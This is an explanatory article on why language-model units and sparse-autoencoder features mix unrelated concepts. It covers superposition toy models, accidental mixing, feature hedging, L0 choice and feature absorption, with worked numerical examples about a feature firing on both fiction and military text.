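# Polysemanticity and Genre in Language-Model Features: Why One Feature Can Fire on Both Fiction and Military Text

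## What is a feature, and what does it mean for one to be mixed?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. The computation uses many thousands of numbers whose meanings nobody sets in advance, and interpretability researchers try to find out what they represent. Much of this research looks for *features*, units that a second, smaller network extracts from the first. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, but some respond to texts that seem to have little in common. For example, a feature might fire on both a revenge novel and an account of a covert military raid. It might represent one idea, two ideas, or something less like an idea, such as a way of telling a story.

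### Tokens, activations and directions

Software first splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 9B, an open model that Google released in 2024, has 42 layers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, a few thousand long in a model of this size, and each layer adjusts the list based on the surrounding text. The numbers at a given layer are that layer's *activations*. The word "strike" has a different list after layer 20 than after layer 5, and the later list is more likely to reflect whether the text is about a labour dispute or an air force.

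A *neuron* is a single unit inside a layer, and its activation on a given token is a single number. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron per concept as the ideal, because a person could then learn what each number means by looking at the inputs that raise it. In real models, a concept more often corresponds to a pattern of activations across many neurons, some higher and some lower. Written as a vector, this pattern is a *direction*, and the amount of it in a token's activations indicates how strongly the concept is present.

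### The sparse autoencoder

A list of several thousand numbers can point in infinitely many directions, so the hard part is picking out the ones that matter. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons.

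Call the activations for one token x. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b_d) + b_e)

From the inside out, the formula first subtracts a learned baseline b_d from x. It then multiplies the result by a learned matrix W, which has one row per feature, and each row gives a score for how well x matches some pattern. Next, it adds b_e, a learned offset for each feature that in practice works much like a threshold. ReLU then replaces every negative score with zero. The result is one number per feature, called the feature's activation, and a feature *fires* on a token when its activation is above zero.

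The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from those numbers:

x ≈ b_d + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature, d₂ that of the second, and so on. The full set of features is the *dictionary*. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following sum small, averaged over a very large number of tokens (8 billion, for Bricken and colleagues):

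(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x))

The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalizes activation, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The directions need a fixed length, or some equivalent correction, because otherwise training could lower the second term without changing the first, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

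A toy example shows the effect of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, x = (1.2, 1.6), with a baseline of zero and a dictionary of three directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Two reconstructions are exact. One uses 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, for a total activation of 2.8. The other uses only the third direction, with an activation of 2.0. Both have zero error, so the second has the lower loss because its total activation is lower. The loss is the same whether (0.6, 0.8) represents one concept or two that happened to occur together. Because the training objective doesn't refer to meaning, the hope that features will match human concepts depends on concepts being sparse in the same way.

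Models appear to store more concepts than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions (*superposition*), so dictionaries are usually much larger than the layers they describe. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features fired on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which is enough to be useful but leaves up to 35% unexplained.

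### How a person meets a feature

A row of W is hard to interpret on its own, so people usually study features on web pages, most often on Neuronpedia. This open-source platform lets anyone search more than 50 million features and other vectors, including some from 2026 models such as Gemma 4. A typical page shows three things that bear on what a feature means.

The first is a set of *top-activating examples*, the passages in a text collection that activate the feature most strongly, with colour marking the tokens where it fires. Google DeepMind (2024), introducing the Gemma Scope autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, gave an example in which the highlighted words include "hot" in "hot cakes", "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus" and "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". The words are unrelated, but a reader soon sees that the phrases are all idioms.

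An *automatic label* is a short description of a feature written by a language model. According to Neuronpedia's guide *SAE Features*, the platform has shown the top activations of many features to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 and asked what each feature is about. One of Neuronpedia's labelling methods gives the model 24 tokens around the point of highest activation and the ten output words that the feature promotes most. A label made this way summarises the feature's strongest activations, because the labelling model does not see the much larger number of places where the feature fires weakly.

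Finally, a feature's promoted output words are the tokens it makes more likely to come next when it fires. Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the promoted words are those with high scores. This calculation is close to exact in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, but it is a rougher guide in a deep model, where later layers also transform the feature's contribution.

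### Mixed, single and broad

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls a neuron polysemantic when it responds to many unrelated concepts, and notes that one layer can contain both polysemantic neurons and neurons with one clear meaning. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applies the idea to the units of sparse autoencoders. It describes a monosemantic unit as one that concentrates on one concept, and notes that a dictionary needs at least as many units as there are concepts if no two concepts may share a unit.

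A unit is *polysemantic*, or mixed, if it responds to two or more unrelated concepts, meaning concepts that no single non-trivial description covers. It is *monosemantic* if it responds to only one concept. The description must be non-trivial because a phrase as vague as "things people write about" fits any feature. Deciding what counts as non-trivial takes judgement, and two careful people can disagree about a borderline case.

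A feature can fire on many subjects without being mixed. Templeton and colleagues describe one that fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. "Transit infrastructure" covers all of these and excludes most other text, so this is a *broad feature*, one that fires on a single abstract concept wherever it occurs. The examples for a broad feature can look as scattered as those for a mixed one.

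Bricken and colleagues found a narrow feature for Arabic script. The script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired and 98% of those where its activation was above 5. The neuron whose activations followed the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. Someone inspecting the model neuron by neuron would have missed the Arabic feature. This example doesn't show that neurons are always the worse unit to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can provide as sparse a description as autoencoder features do.

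Polysemanticity is also easy to confuse with *polysemy*, the ordinary ambiguity of words. "Bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, and a unit that fires on both may simply detect the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tested for this by comparing neuron activations within pairs of sentences. Some pairs shared a word but not a meaning, and others shared a meaning but not a word. Across nine models and 407 ambiguous words, the shared word consistently produced more overlap. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

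Sparse autoencoders did not remove the effect. Between 18% and 36% of the features active on ambiguous words failed to separate the words' senses, and a dictionary four times as large did no better. One GPT-2 feature fired about equally on both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "win". Its automatically generated label described intensifying adjectives and adverbs.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that deeper layers help distinguish a word's senses. Still, a feature that fires on "engagement" in both romance novels and combat reports might be tracking only the word. Anyone who suspects a mixed feature should check early whether the same few words account for the activation in both kinds of text.

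### Two puzzling cases

The best-known mixed unit in a language model is a neuron that Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023. It responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to get a page from a server) and Korean text. Any description broad enough to cover all four would also cover nearly everything else. This neuron is the standard example of why researchers turned to autoencoders.

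Feature 93143 is harder. It belongs to a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 features for layer 20 of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a study of how narrow training can make a model misbehave more widely, list it as "Clandestine Operation Framing", a title that GPT-5-mini wrote. Its page on Neuronpedia carries four automatic labels by four different models:

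| Labelling model | What the label covers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Heists and covert operations |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Heist, assassination, mission, sabotage |
| GPT-5-mini | Crimes, violent attacks and organised illicit missions |
| GPT-5 | Clandestine, mission-like actions, including heists, assassinations and tactical operations, with their planning and the people involved |

The two labels describe similar but different concepts. A drunken assault fits only the GPT-5-mini label, while a lawful reconnaissance patrol behind enemy lines fits only the GPT-5 label if the GPT-5-mini label is read strictly. The output words that the feature promotes don't settle which concept it represents. The top ten include "heist" and "sabotage", but most of the others look like scraps of computer code, such as "matchCondition" and "UserScript".

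The feature fires on 0.137% of tokens, or roughly one in 730. The page's text sample has 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, a little over three million tokens, so the feature fires about 4,300 times in it. A person or a labelling model looks at a few dozen of these firings at most, usually the strongest.

The list of things the 2023 neuron responds to shows plainly that it is mixed. Feature 93143 is harder to judge. Its label sounds sensible and may well be right, but heists appear largely in films and novels, tactical operations largely in military writing and games, and assassinations in history books, news and thrillers. A capable language model asked to describe such a collection in one line will probably find a phrase that fits, whether or not the feature represents a single concept. The pairing of romance or revenge fiction with covert military operations is hypothetical. Feature 93143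 is the closest documented case, though none of the four labels mentions romance.

A feature might fire on both fiction and military text for any of four reasons, and more than one can apply at once.

- Both kinds of text may contain a shared concept, for instance a secret plan against an enemy, which an avenger in a novel and a commando unit can each have.
- The feature may follow a shared manner of writing, much as Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, found features whose activation rises with how strongly a text reads as a story.
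- It may be a real mixture, in which unrelated concepts have ended up in one learned unit.
- Or the pattern may be an accident of which examples somebody inspected: Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a neuron in the language model BERT whose strongest examples were questions about songs in one text collection and sentences about dated events in another.

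## Why does a network store unrelated things in overlapping directions?

The standard explanation is that training leads a unit to respond to two unrelated concepts because sharing saves space. Sharing also makes it harder for later layers to distinguish which concept activated the unit, but on this account, that causes little trouble when the concepts rarely appear together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this overlap in networks small enough to understand completely. The paper starts from the observation that text contains far more concepts than a layer has neurons, most of them rare. Hardly any tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example. A layer that gave each concept it stored its own dimension would have to leave most concepts out.

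### Two concepts in one dimension

The toy model takes a list of concept strengths, x, in which an entry is zero if the concept is absent and positive if it is present. It compresses the list into a shorter list of activations, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one concept. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction, and b is a learned offset for each concept. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with extra weight on the concepts the experimenters chose to treat as important. The experimenters also supply the list of concepts, which nobody has for a real language model, so they can check whether each concept was preserved after compression.

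The smallest interesting case has two concepts and one dimension. Let W = (1, −1) and b = 0. The only activation is then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Suppose each concept is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, and has strength 1 when present.

| Concepts present | h | Output | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.9801 |
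| First only | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Second only | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | 0.0001 |

The model recovers either concept exactly when it occurs alone, but recovers neither when they occur together. The expected squared error is 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002. Keeping the first concept and always outputting zero for the second would give an error of 0.01, which is 50 times as large. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the same example for any frequency p. The expected error is 2p² with sharing and p with one concept dropped, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

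This depends on the ReLU. Without it, the first concept on its own would produce the output (1, −1), which is wrong by 1 in the second entry. The expected error would be 0.02, twice the expected error from dropping a concept. Shi and colleagues also show that no linear formula applied to h can explain more than half of either concept's variance, however rare the concepts are, whereas the ReLU version explains about 99% at a frequency of 1%. Someone who searches a layer with linear formulas could therefore miss a concept that the network stores quite accurately.

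The calculation also works without assuming independence. If both concepts are present with probability q, sharing gives an expected loss of 2q, which is lower than the loss from dropping the second concept as long as q is less than half of p. Sharing causes no loss for two concepts that never occur together, but for two that always do, the loss is 0.02, which is worse than dropping one.

Romance dialogue and military jargon are close to the second extreme. A passage in one genre uses little of the other's vocabulary, so the two probably occur together less often than independent concepts would. If each were present on 1% of tokens and both were present on one token in 100,000, the expected error would be 0.00002. Nearly all of that error would come from texts such as wartime romances, which are a small part of the text a language model processes.

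### How one neuron comes to fire on both

The two concepts in the example have opposite directions, so the activation is positive for one and negative for the other. A unit that fires above zero would therefore respond to only one of them. For a unit to fire on both, the space has to be more crowded.

Five concepts can be spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Their first coordinates, which give the first neuron's response to each concept, are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The neuron therefore responds positively to three concepts, strongly to one and weakly to two. If the concept at 0° is romance dialogue and the one at 72° is military jargon, the neuron fires on both only because of their positions on the circle.

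Elhage and colleagues found that training produces this arrangement when concepts are rare enough. When five concepts of varying importance were always present, the model represented the two most important ones in directions at right angles and did not represent the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the model represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

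Neighbours in the pentagon overlap by 0.31, so each concept produces a false signal for two others. A negative offset, b, can remove this signal. If every direction has length 1.2 (to compensate for the offset) and b is about −0.45, a single concept at strength 1 gives an output of 1 for itself and 0 for the others. At strength 0.5, however, its own output is only 0.28. If the concepts at 0° and 144° occur together at full strength, the outputs for both are 0, and the output for the absent concept between them is 0.45. The effect of one concept on the output for another is called *interference*.

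Rotating all the directions together leaves this model's outputs unchanged, so the pentagon's orientation is arbitrary, but it determines which concepts the first neuron responds to. Rotation can make neurons look mixed even when no directions overlap. For example, two concepts at right angles, rotated 45° from the neuron axes, each affect both neurons. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways a neuron can be mixed without superposition.

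In many real layers, each neuron has its own ReLU or a similar function, so the individual neurons matter. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version with a ReLU on the compressed layer, using ten concepts and five neurons. When the concepts were present at least half the time, every neuron had one concept to itself. When they were present 4% of the time or less, each concept corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons make ten pairs, so if every pair is in use, each neuron fires on four concepts, and it takes both neurons in a pair to identify one.

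In a larger network that had to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs with 40 neurons, many neurons had a large weight on one concept and smaller weights on others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main concept, and the other concepts would appear only among the weaker ones. Someone who reads only the top-activating examples could therefore mistake a neuron that also fires on military text for a pure romance neuron.

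Two unrelated concepts share the same direction outright in one case, when both are important and common. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the model with two concepts, one dimension and no offset. He found that the best weights for two such concepts are nearly equal and positive, even if the concepts are independent. This probably doesn't explain mixed genres, because the vocabulary of any one genre is rare in general text.

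### Concepts that occur together

Words from the same genre tend to appear in the same passages, and Elhage and colleagues tested how such correlations affect the directions a model learns. They first trained a model to represent two pairs of concepts in two dimensions. Training put the members of a pair at right angles if they always occurred together, and in opposite directions if they never did. With three co-occurring pairs, which don't fit at right angles in two dimensions, the members of each pair ended up side by side. As the concepts became more frequent, the members of each pair merged into a single direction, one pair after another.

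A further experiment comes closest to the case of genres. It used only ten dimensions for 20 concepts, split into two groups of ten whose members all occurred together. Training gave the concepts within each group nearly perpendicular directions. Ten such directions fill a ten-dimensional space, so the two groups had to overlap with each other. If genres behave like these groups, a concept from romance fiction will overlap mainly with concepts from other genres, and we should expect odd pairings.

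The same pairings might also recur in different models. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations in the data influence which concepts share space. This casts doubt on their earlier hope of detecting mixed neurons by comparing models, which assumed that chance groupings would differ from one model to the next. *Signal in the Noise* reports interference between unrelated features in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, with some of the same patterns in both. Finding romance paired with military text in two models would therefore be weak evidence that the two form a single concept.

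Correlated text can also produce useful overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the artificial concepts with 10,000 common words from Wikipedia articles. Each input listed which of these words appeared in a stretch of text, and the network had to compress and rebuild that list using the same formula as before.

Words that often appeared together got overlapping directions, which helped the network reconstruct them. "December" and "Christmas" point in partly the same direction, so "December" strengthens the output for "Christmas" when both are in the text. When all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the real samples that contained it. The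 offset and the ReLU suppressed most false positives in texts that had the same surrounding words but not "Beatles".

A network stores unrelated things in overlapping directions because doing so can keep its weights small. If it keeps many words apart only by filtering out interference, each word needs a direction of length about one, so the total squared length of the weights grows with the number of words. If it also uses the correlations between words, the total only needs to be about as large as the number of dimensions. Training often includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, which favours the second arrangement. In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, words clustered by meaning when the compressed layer had 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and came back with weight decay.

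I think this conflicts less than it seems to with the 2022 result that co-occurring concepts tend towards right angles, since both studies find positive overlap between correlated concepts when dimensions are scarce. The newer study shows that real text has enough shared structure to make such overlap useful on a large scale.

The feature in the running example could therefore fall between a single concept and a mixture of unrelated ones. Words such as "target", "guards" and "escape" appear together in both heist stories and accounts of raids, which could make their directions overlap. A unit that fires on both kinds of text would then reflect a real regularity, though not necessarily a concept people would name. This is unlikely to explain a unit that fires on both romance dialogue and military jargon, because the two rarely appear in the same passages.

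Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, turned the role of co-occurrence into a measure. For two features of a sparse autoencoder, they define

interference = overlap of the directions × frequency of firing together × average product of the activations when both fire

The overlap between two directions is a poor guide to how much they interfere, because interference also depends on how often the features fire together. Suppose that two features overlap by 0.5 but fire together on one token in 100,000, with an average product of 4. Their interference is 0.00002. Two features that overlap by only 0.05 but fire together on one token in 100, with the same average product, have an interference of 0.002, a hundred times as much. A romance direction and a military direction could therefore lie close together and almost never interact. In autoencoders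 trained on the language model Pythia-160M, the more constrained designs selectively reduced the overlap between features that fire together.

### Mixing by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) offers an alternative explanation, in which a neuron can come to represent unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. A network starts training with random weights, so one neuron will happen to match each concept best. If training favours sparse activations, it strengthens the best match and weakens the others, until only one neuron represents the concept. Sometimes the same neuron is the best match for two concepts, and it may end up representing both.

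With n concepts and m neurons, any two concepts have the same best-matching neuron by chance with probability 1/m. There are about n²/2 pairs of concepts, so about n²/(2m) pairs collide on average. In the simplest version of the model, roughly half of these collisions last, those where the two concepts have weights of opposite sign. That leaves about n²/(4m) mixed neurons. For 256 concepts, the formula predicts 64 mixed neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with these numbers of concepts and neurons closely matched the formula.

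The simplest version has two weaknesses as an explanation of mixed genres. Weights of opposite sign raise the neuron's activation for one concept and lower it for the other, which is not the same as firing on both. The training inputs also contained only one concept at a time, so the sharing never caused an error that training could correct. Training might separate concepts that sometimes appeared together, but unrelated concepts rarely do in real text, so the pressure to separate them would be weak.

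A network could contain some neurons mixed by superposition and others mixed by accident. A wider layer should remove the need for superposition, but it should only make accidental mixing less common. As Shi and colleagues point out, examining a single mixed neuron doesn't show how it became mixed. On either account, its concepts may be unrelated.

### How far the toy results carry over

The basic result is solid for toy models. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced parts of it, although the Redwood group found that the conditions for sharing changed considerably with the activation function. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) used a different toy model and found the same broad pattern, with concepts of similar importance more likely to share.

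The evidence from real networks is less direct. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to appear in real networks, along with a combination of mixed and single-concept neurons, but they were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes. Their model predicts more mixing where concepts are rarer. This fits the image-recognition network InceptionV1, whose later layers detect more specific things and contain more mixed neurons. But the accidental account also predicts many mixed neurons, and some neurons that seem mixed may not be responding to unrelated things. Ait Hou and Hwa note that earlier work on superposition had not checked whether the texts that activate a neuron simply share a word.

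Width is another difference. Shi and colleagues give a standard lower bound on the largest overlap among d directions of length one in m dimensions:

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

With five directions in two dimensions, the largest overlap between any two must be at least 0.61. With 131,072 directions in 4,000 dimensions, roughly the scale of feature 93143's dictionary, that minimum falls to about 0.016. Lack of space therefore forces only slight overlaps between individual concepts in a layer of realistic size. If two unrelated concepts overlap strongly in such a layer, a shortage of dimensions isn't enough to explain it. It is more plausible that the concepts rarely occur together or that training happened to produce the overlap.

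The toy models also assume that each concept is a single direction, whereas language models represent some quantities along curves or in several dimensions. A toy model reconstructs its input, while a language model predicts the next token, and an overlap that ruins a reconstruction may not harm a prediction. The error figures above therefore show why sharing directions can help, but they don't measure how much it harms a language model's predictions in practice.

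Autoencoders like the one behind feature 93143 are supposed to separate overlapping directions, and this should work best when concepts are rare. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an autoencoder can fully recover the original concepts when they are extremely sparse, but generally not otherwise. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes mixing inside autoencoders to concepts that often occur together. Romance dialogue and military jargon rarely occur together, which lets a network store them in overlapping directions but should also make them comparatively easy for an autoencoder to separate.

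## Why do sparse autoencoder features still mix concepts?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts that individual neurons mix, and the autoencoders partly succeeded. Some of the remaining mixing was already in the language model's activations, and some comes from the autoencoder's own training. It is hard to tell these two sources apart by looking only at examples of text that activate a feature.

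### How far the autoencoder got

Bricken and colleagues had a co-author, Adam Jermyn, score features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. To cover weak activations as well as strong ones, the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't even guess what it represented. The median for feature intervals was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

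They also had the language model Claude write a description of each unit and then guess, from the description alone, whether the unit promoted a given output word. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the layer's real activations, the model being studied kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%.

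This is good evidence that features are much cleaner than neurons, although it comes from a one-layer model and a single human judge gave the scores. It doesn't show that each feature represents only one concept. Weak activations fitted the descriptions less well than strong ones, and Bricken and colleagues suspected that some mixing occurred among the weak activations. One possible explanation they gave is that a feature's direction may be at a slight angle to the concept's.

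In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025), Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues made a similar comparison on larger models. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then measured the overlap between the lists. In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap across all four lists was about 38% for the model's own units, but only about 18% for the features in a dictionary of roughly 16,000. It was lower still for a dictionary four times as large. The drop is more informative than the 18% itself, because a feature that fires on nearly every word would appear in all four lists without mixing concepts in any interesting sense.

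Bricken and colleagues tried to train a language model with clean neurons by allowing very few to fire at once. This removed superposition, but the neurons stayed mixed. Their explanation uses a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common cues, A to D, that never occur together and are each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly after A but is left with three equally likely words after any other cue, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model is always left with two equally likely words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss even though no directions overlap. This particular argument doesn't apply to an autoencoder, which minimises squared error instead of prediction loss, but minimising squared error can also favour mixed features.

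### One feature for two concepts

Suppose a model represents romance dialogue with a unit vector u and military jargon with a unit vector v, and their dot product u·v is c. The two concepts never occur together, each is present on a fraction p of tokens, and each has strength 1 when present. The dictionary has only one feature left for both. If that feature's direction is the unit vector d, the smallest possible squared error is 1 − (u·d)² in reconstructing u and 1 − (v·d)² in reconstructing v.

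The feature could serve romance alone, with d = u. The error is then zero on romance and 1 − c² on military text, so the expected error is

p(1 − c²)

Alternatively, d could lie halfway between the two, at (u + v)/√(2 + 2c). Its overlap with each concept is √((1 + c)/2), which leaves an error of (1 − c)/2 on each. Adding the two concepts together gives

p(1 − c)

With p = 0.01 and c = 0.3, representing only one concept gives a loss of 0.0091, while merging the two gives a lower loss of 0.0070. The merged feature fires at 0.81 on both kinds of text. Its top-activating examples would be an even mixture of love scenes and field reports, even though the model represents the two concepts in directions about 73° apart. A feature for romance alone would fire at 1 on romance. On military text it would fire at 0.3, or not at all if its threshold were high enough.

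With c = 0, both options give an error of 0.01, so merging has no benefit. In general, representing only one concept gives 1 + c times the error of merging, so the benefit depends on how much the directions already overlap. In a layer of realistic size, a shortage of dimensions forces an overlap of only about 0.016, so merging would reduce the error by less than 2%. The sparsity penalty also works against merging, because a merged feature fires strongly on two concepts instead of one. In the example with c = 0.3, a penalty weight λ above about 0.7 would make the romance-only feature the better choice.

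A merged feature may therefore reflect an overlap that was in the model before anyone trained an autoencoder. That overlap could be meaningful if, for example, romance and military text both involve loyalty under pressure and the model represents this as a component common to u and v. It could also be interference between two directions that ended up close together because they rarely conflict. The autoencoder merges them equally readily in both cases, so we can't tell from the merged feature which explanation is correct.

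A second feature would remove the incentive. One encoder row could be (u − cv)/(1 − c²), which gives exactly 1 on romance and 0 on military text, and the other could do the reverse. Each feature would then fire only on its own concept, with no error. But having enough features doesn't solve every problem. Cui and colleagues describe a case where two concepts have opposite directions and are present together at strengths 1.0 and 0.8. An autoencoder with the correct directions recovers them as 0.2 and 0. Similarly, in a wartime romance, the romance feature could fire weakly and the military feature not at all, so texts that combine the genres could be missing from both features' examples.

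### Dictionaries that are too narrow

A sparse autoencoder can also mix concepts whose directions don't overlap, if the concepts are correlated and the autoencoder has too few features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this *hedging* in *Feature Hedging* and demonstrated it with two concepts at right angles and an autoencoder with a single feature. The first concept was present a quarter of the time, and they varied how often the second appeared with it.

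| Second concept present, when the first is present | Second concept present, when the first is absent | What the feature learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | The first concept only |
| 20% | 0% | The first concept plus some of the second, about a quarter as much |
| 20% | 10% | The same kind of mixture, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| 10% | 20% | The first concept minus some of the second, at any penalty |

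The autoencoder can reduce its squared error by guessing the average amount of the second concept. The learned baseline supplies this guess when the feature is silent, and the feature adjusts it up or down when it fires. In the last row, the second concept appears 20% of the time when the first is absent but only 10% when it is present, so the best fixed correction is −0.1. Once the autoencoder had a feature for each concept, it learned both correctly in the two cases of ordinary correlation.

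The last row matters most for unrelated genres. Romance dialogue and military jargon appear together less often than chance would predict, so hedging should add a small *negative* component of military jargon to a romance feature, making it fire less on military text. Hedging is therefore a poor explanation for a feature that fires on both love scenes and troop movements, though it could easily explain one that blends heists with raids, whose vocabularies do occur together.

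To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues continued training two copies of a trained autoencoder, one with 64 new features and one without. If the old features had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new features now cover. The researchers measured how much of the change in the old features' directions lay along the new ones, then subtracted what random directions would give. In Gemma 2 2B, the result was above zero at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536, and much higher at 4,096 and below. In a separate test, they added a single feature, which learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that mostly appears in such links.

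Feature 93143's dictionary is twice as wide as the widest in these tests, but it was trained on a model that has more than three times as many parameters and probably represents more concepts. Some hedging is likely in this dictionary too, though the experiments give no way to estimate how much.

### Too few features active at once

A dictionary with enough features can still mix concepts if it allows too few features to fire on each token. Researchers usually treat *L0*, the average number of features that fire per token, as a free choice between simplicity and accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, which is the average number of concepts present per token.

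The smallest test used five concepts whose directions were at right angles, with two present on average. The first concept tended to appear with each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, the autoencoder learned all five correctly. With L0 set to 1.8, training moved it away from the correct dictionary it started with, and the features for the other four concepts each took on some of the first. If the first concept instead tended to be absent when the others were present, their features took on a negative amount of it.

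A larger test had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture. This mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have favored the wrong one. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also caused mixing but left many features correct. When L0 was later changed to 11, autoencoders that had started too high fully recovered, but those that had started too low did not.

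The number of concepts per token in a real model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect way to find the correct L0. Features that have absorbed pieces of the same concepts should overlap, so the average overlap between features should be lowest near the correct L0. This held in toy models. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and features were also most useful for classifying text at an L0 of around 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 under 100.

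This is a plausible reason to expect some mixing in most published dictionaries, but the figure of 200 is rough. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the overlap barely changed across a wide range of higher L0 settings, so the measure is better for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one. The paper also suggests that the same L0 can be too high for some features in a dictionary and too low for others.

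Whether a feature mixes in another concept positively or negatively again depends on how the two concepts correlate. For example, a feature for French poetry can contain a meaningless negative Harry Potter component because the two seldom appear together. A low L0 could therefore make a military feature noisier without making it fire on romance.

### Features with holes

Sometimes a feature doesn't fire where its description implies it should. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 fires on most words that start with "S" and detects them with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would mean no false alarms and no misses). But it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, fires instead.

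Feature 1085 also supplies the first-letter information that the missing feature would have supplied. Its direction contains a little of the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as feature 6510's does, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so the total contribution is similar. Setting feature 1085 to zero greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter. After the experimenters removed the "starts with S" part from feature 1085, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

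The sparsity penalty causes features to mix concepts. As in the earlier toy example with three directions, one feature that points between two concepts can reproduce both with less total activation than two separate features would need. The penalty also causes *feature absorption*, which occurs when one concept is always present whenever another is. For example, "short" always starts with "S", so the dictionary can build "starts with S" into its feature for "short" and leave the general "starts with S" feature off for that word without losing accuracy.

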